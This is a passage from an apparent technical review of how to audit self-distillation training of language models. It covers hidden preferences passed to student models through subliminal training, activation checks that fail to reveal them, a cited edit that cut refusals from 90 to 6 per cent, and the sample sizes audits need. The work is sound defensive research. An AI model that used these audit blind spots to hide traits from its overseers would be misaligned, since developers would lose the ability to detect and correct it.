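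Persona-vector screening measures how far the activations on each training text lie along vectors for character traits, such as sycophancy. This can flag a text that expresses a trait, even if a reader would overlook it. But it only covers traits for which the developer has a vector. Hadley and Gultepe's negative result also suggests that activations may contain no sign of a signal hidden in number lists or arithmetic.

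### Comparing the student before and after training

After training the student, a developer can examine what changed inside it. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Minder and colleagues compared activations before and after subliminal training and found that the difference can reveal the implanted behaviour. A developer can interpret the difference by listing the words it promotes, or by adding it to the original model's activations and observing how the model behaves.

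Hadley and Gultepe could read the hidden preference this way in students of steered teachers, but not in students of prompted teachers, even though those students had also acquired it. A student may therefore have acquired a hidden preference even if the comparison shows nothing readable.

For SPD, the most useful comparison is between a student trained on projected text and one trained by PSR on unaltered text. Both learn from the same questions in the same way, so subtracting one student's activations from the other's removes much of the change caused by retraining alone. The test texts should be unrelated to mathematics, because otherwise the difference will mostly reflect the new layout of the solutions.

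Direct tests of behaviour are still necessary, and the areas *SteeringSafety* covers are a reasonable place to start. The developer should run these tests with the system prompt that will be used in deployment, because a different prompt can hide most of a trait, as it did with the wolf preference in Nief and colleagues' student model.

### Loss of expressed uncertainty

Training a model on its own text can remove useful behaviour that the standard score doesn't measure. Kim, Luo and colleagues, in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that self-distillation in mathematics can both shorten a model's reasoning and lower its accuracy. They trace the harm to the loss of phrases that express uncertainty during reasoning. Giving the teacher rich information, such as a solution, suppresses these phrases. The student then improves quickly on problems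 like those in training but does worse on unfamiliar ones, where doubting a step and changing course would help. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, performance fell by up to 40 per cent.

SPD's hooked model isn't given a solution, so this cause doesn't apply directly. But the published samples give some reason for concern, because the projected solutions are mostly shorter than the normal ones, and the wrong answer to the runner problem is stated as firmly as the right answer to the egg problem.

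A quick first test is to count phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" in the training text and in the student's answers. A lower count isn't harmful in itself, because some models repeat such phrases needlessly. Harder problems from outside the training set and problems with missing information, such as the egg problem without a price, can show whether the student has lost anything that matters. If the student used to notice the missing information but now gives a confident number, it has got worse, even if its GSM8K score has gone up.

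### Testing again after later training

Developers often fine-tune a model again after release, and this can undo earlier changes in behaviour. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built two steering edits into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit suppressed refusals and the other shortened answers. They then trained the edited models further, using either supervised fine-tuning on general instructions or reinforcement learning from human feedback. The table gives averages over the five models.

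| Stage | Harmful prompts refused | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 107.8 |
| After the edit | 6% | 60.7 |
| Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 68.6 |
| Edit, then reinforcement learning | 7% | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed 69 per cent of the effect on refusals on average, although only about 0.1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were refusals. Reinforcement learning removed 2 per cent. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the gap doesn't show that one method preserves the effect better than the other. Results also varied widely between models. After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models kept the whole effect on answer length, Qwen3-14B kept 29 per cent and SOLAR-10.7B kept none.

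On average, further training restored only 0.4 per cent of what the edit had removed from the weights, even where refusals came back. The models produced the old behaviour in another way, so inspecting the weights would have been misleading.

An SPD student learns a LoRA correction from text rather than having such an edit in its weights, so these percentages don't apply to it. But its gains could fade in the same way, and later training could weaken or strengthen a side effect. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the steered behaviour again after further training. For SPD, this should include repeating the safety tests.

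### Which models to compare in an SPD audit

An audit of an SPD run needs at least four models: the untrained model, a PSR student, a student trained on text projected with a subspace from shuffled labels, and the SPD student. Without the PSR and shuffled-label students, the developer can see that something changed but not which step changed it. The next table shows how to read the results, using invented refusal rates on harmful prompts.

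| Untrained | PSR | Shuffled subspace | SPD | Likely source of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 95% | 95% | retraining on the model's own text |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 95% | projection in general |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 95% | the directions SPD selected |

The PSR student is especially important because retraining on unaltered text lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MBPP score by about 20 points. A developer who compared only the untrained model with a damaged SPD student might blame the projection for harm caused by the rest of the pipeline. A student trained on text generated with a random subspace of the same rank would be a useful fifth model.

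The audit needs nine training runs, with three random seeds for each of the three kinds of student. Each run takes 70 minutes for the smallest model on GSM8K, so all nine take about 10.5 hours.

### How many test questions an audit needs

Suppose a model answers 50 per cent of questions correctly before training, and the developer wants to notice a fall to 47 per cent. The usual standard is a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall, known as 80 per cent power. If the two models answer different questions, the number needed for each is

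$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.2500 + 0.2491}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}353$$

or about 4,400 with a small margin. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two standards.

Giving both models the same questions usually reduces this number a good deal. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference, so only the changes count. If training turns a share $l$ of all questions from right to wrong and a share $g$ from wrong to right, then

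$$n \approx 7.85\;\frac{l+g}{(l-g)^2}$$

If 9 per cent of the answers change from right to wrong and 6 per cent from wrong to right, the developer needs about 1,300 questions, so GSM8K's full test set of 1,319 would be just enough. If 30 per cent of the answers change, the developer needs about 2,600. If the two models' answers are unrelated, half of them change and the developer again needs about 4,400.

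Hao and colleagues' test sets are far too small for this purpose. The table shows the smallest drop from a score of 50 per cent that each test set could detect with 80 per cent power, assuming the two scores are independent.

| Test items | Benchmarks | Smallest detectable fall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | GSM8K, SVAMP | 19 points |
| 200 | MMLU | 14 points |
| 257 | MBPP | 12 points |
| 300 | BBH | 11 points |

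A test with 100 questions would detect a true fall of three points only about 7 per cent of the time, barely above the 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The mathematics student's score on BBH fell from 32.7 to 31.7 per cent. Confirming a fall that small would take about 34,000 questions per model without pairing the models' answers by question, so the published result could reflect a modest loss, a modest gain or no change.

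Changes in rare failures can take fewer questions to detect. If refusals drop from 99 to 97 per cent, the number of harmful answers triples. To detect that drop, a developer needs about 770 harmful prompts per model without pairing the models' answers to each prompt. The audit should also include harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 measures and a 5 per cent risk on each, the developer should expect one false alarm on average even if the student is unharmed. The developer can use new questions to repeat any test that shows a problem, or set a stricter standard from the start. Keeping the total risk at 5 per cent across ten measures raises the number of questions needed for a paired comparison from about 1,300 to about 2,200.

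Finding no statistically significant fall in the score doesn't show that there was no fall. It is better to decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, then check whether the 95 per cent confidence interval rules out anything worse. With 1,300 shared questions and 15 per cent of answers changed, the interval extends about 2.1 points either side of the result, so if the score stays the same, the developer can rule out a loss of three points. With only 100 questions, it extends 7.6 points either side, and even a loss of seven points can't be ruled out.

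Asking more questions makes the comparison between two particular students more precise, but it doesn't make up for too few training runs, because another random seed could produce a student with different side effects. The developer should report each seed separately, since an average could hide one bad student among three.

### What the SPD experiments covered

The table below compares a suggested audit with the checks that Hao and colleagues report. The suggested sample sizes are based on the calculations above, except for the 512 texts, which follow Hadley and Gultepe. The 400 problems with missing information would be enough to detect a fall from 60 to 50 per cent in how often the student identifies the gap.

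| Check | Suggested size | Reported for SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Hooked model: benchmark scores | 1,300 shared questions per test | yes, 100 to 300 items, smallest model |
| Hooked model: problems from another field | 1,300 shared questions | one example |
| Hooked model: divergence on neutral prompts | 500 full answers | no |
| Text: errors, length and diversity | every solution | a few samples |
| Text: gradients along the predicted shift | 512 solutions per set | no |
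| Student: benchmarks in other fields | 1,300 shared questions per test | yes, 100 to 300 items, smallest model |
| Student: refusals | 770 harmful prompts, 770 similar harmless ones | no |
| Student: problems with missing information | 400 | no |
| Student: activations compared with the PSR student's | 512 unrelated texts | no |
| Student after further training | the same tests again | no |

Hao and colleagues included PSR for all six models, which many audits would lack. They tested the shuffled subspace only on the smallest model, and only with the math benchmarks GSM8K and SVAMP, so we can't tell from their results whether a change in programming or general knowledge came from the selected directions or from projection in general. They leave testing on more varied and high-stakes tasks to future work.

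If a developer has time for only part of this list, the refusal tests and the problems with missing information should come first. They need fewer questions than the benchmark comparisons and cover behaviour that none of SPD's six benchmarks measures.
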